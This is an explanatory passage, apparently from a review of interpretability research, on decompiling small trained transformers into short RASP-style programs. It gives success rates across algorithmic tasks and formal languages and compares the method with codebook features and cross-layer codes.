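The first line gives the shares of "a", "b" and the start marker in the text so far. Averages normally don't show how many symbols there are, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share is 1/N for a text of N symbols. The program can therefore test whether the depth is below four by checking whether the share of "a" minus the share of "b" is less than four times the share of the start marker. The researchers inferred this rule, which isn't written in the code, from what the function in the second line does with sample inputs.

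The sorting program can look for "the next larger number that is present", which a single-match head in a Transformer Program can't do. Its score table gives the highest values to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and the scores decrease from there. A later function keeps only the strongest candidate.

### Which models gave short programs

The researchers trained models on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program agreed with the model on at least 90% of inputs, where agreement means the same prediction at every scored position. These are the results for the model that coped best with long inputs on each of the 11 algorithmic tasks:

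| Task | Accuracy at lengths 101–150 | Short program found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most frequent symbol | 99.7% | yes |
| Majority of two symbols | 100.0% | yes |
| Three interleaved majorities | 97.9% | yes |
| Sort distinct numbers | 100.0% | yes |
| Count from one number to another | 99.3% | yes |
| Copy, no repeated symbols | 99.1% | yes |
| Copy backwards, no repeated symbols | 99.6% | yes |
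| Copy, no repeated pairs | 99.7% | yes |
| Copy, repeats allowed | 0.0% | no |
| Even or odd number of 1s | 63.2% | no |
| Binary addition | 0.0% | no |

On 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by simple rules, the method recovered programs for nine of the 14 models that could handle longer inputs and for none of the three that could not. It succeeded for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep but not for brackets nested up to three deep, so success depends on the particular trained model as well as on the task.

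A model's accuracy at the lengths it was trained on doesn't predict whether it is interpretable. Two models copied strings without repeated symbols perfectly at their training lengths. The model with two layers and one head per layer also copied 99.1% of longer strings correctly, and the program extracted from it was an induction head. The model with four layers and four heads per layer got every longer string wrong, and extraction produced no short program.

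A program may be complicated only because it has to match a model's erratic answers on long inputs. The researchers therefore repeated the first pruning stage on six models that did well only at familiar lengths, using only inputs of those lengths. This worked for three models but still failed for the other three, even though their answers on these inputs were almost always right.

The random seed also affects whether the method succeeds. In ten runs on each of the eight successful tasks, using one architecture per task, the method decompiled 56 of the 80 models. It succeeded in all ten runs for sorting but in only one for counting. Successful runs on the same task often produced similar programs. The ten models that found the most frequent symbol had seven different sets of remaining connections, but all gave the same program.

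### What each method changes and how far it reaches

| | Codebook features | Cross-layer codes | Decompilation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discreteness comes in | during fine-tuning | after training | after training |
| Original model | changes | stays the same | stays the same |
| Input to the first layer | ordinary embedding | ordinary embedding | one-hot token and position |
| Approximation | activations become sums of k codes | one code, plus a decoder, predicts a later layer | constant normalization, pruned paths, simpler functions |
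| Largest model | 410 million parameters | LLaMA-2-7b | four layers, 256 numbers per token |

A codebook model computes with its codes, so the set of active codes is exact for that model, but the model itself only approximates the one it was made from. A decompiled program also only approximates the original model. The final programs agreed with their models on 95% of inputs on average, so their outputs differ somewhere on about one input in 20.

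The sizes in the last row aren't directly comparable either. LLaMA-2-7b has about 17 times as many parameters as the largest codebook model, but Garg and colleagues attached only a single codebook, between two of its layers. Their main comparison with other methods includes only the much smaller RoBERTa and BERT. The decompiled models have roughly three million parameters in their layers, but the program covers everything from the input to the prediction.

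*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* doesn't try to decompile a language model. The paper suggests that a short program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because the training text is so varied. It suggests that a language model more plausibly contains short programs for particular tasks, since induction heads occur in real models. Extracting one of these programs would require separating it from everything else the model does with the same tokens.
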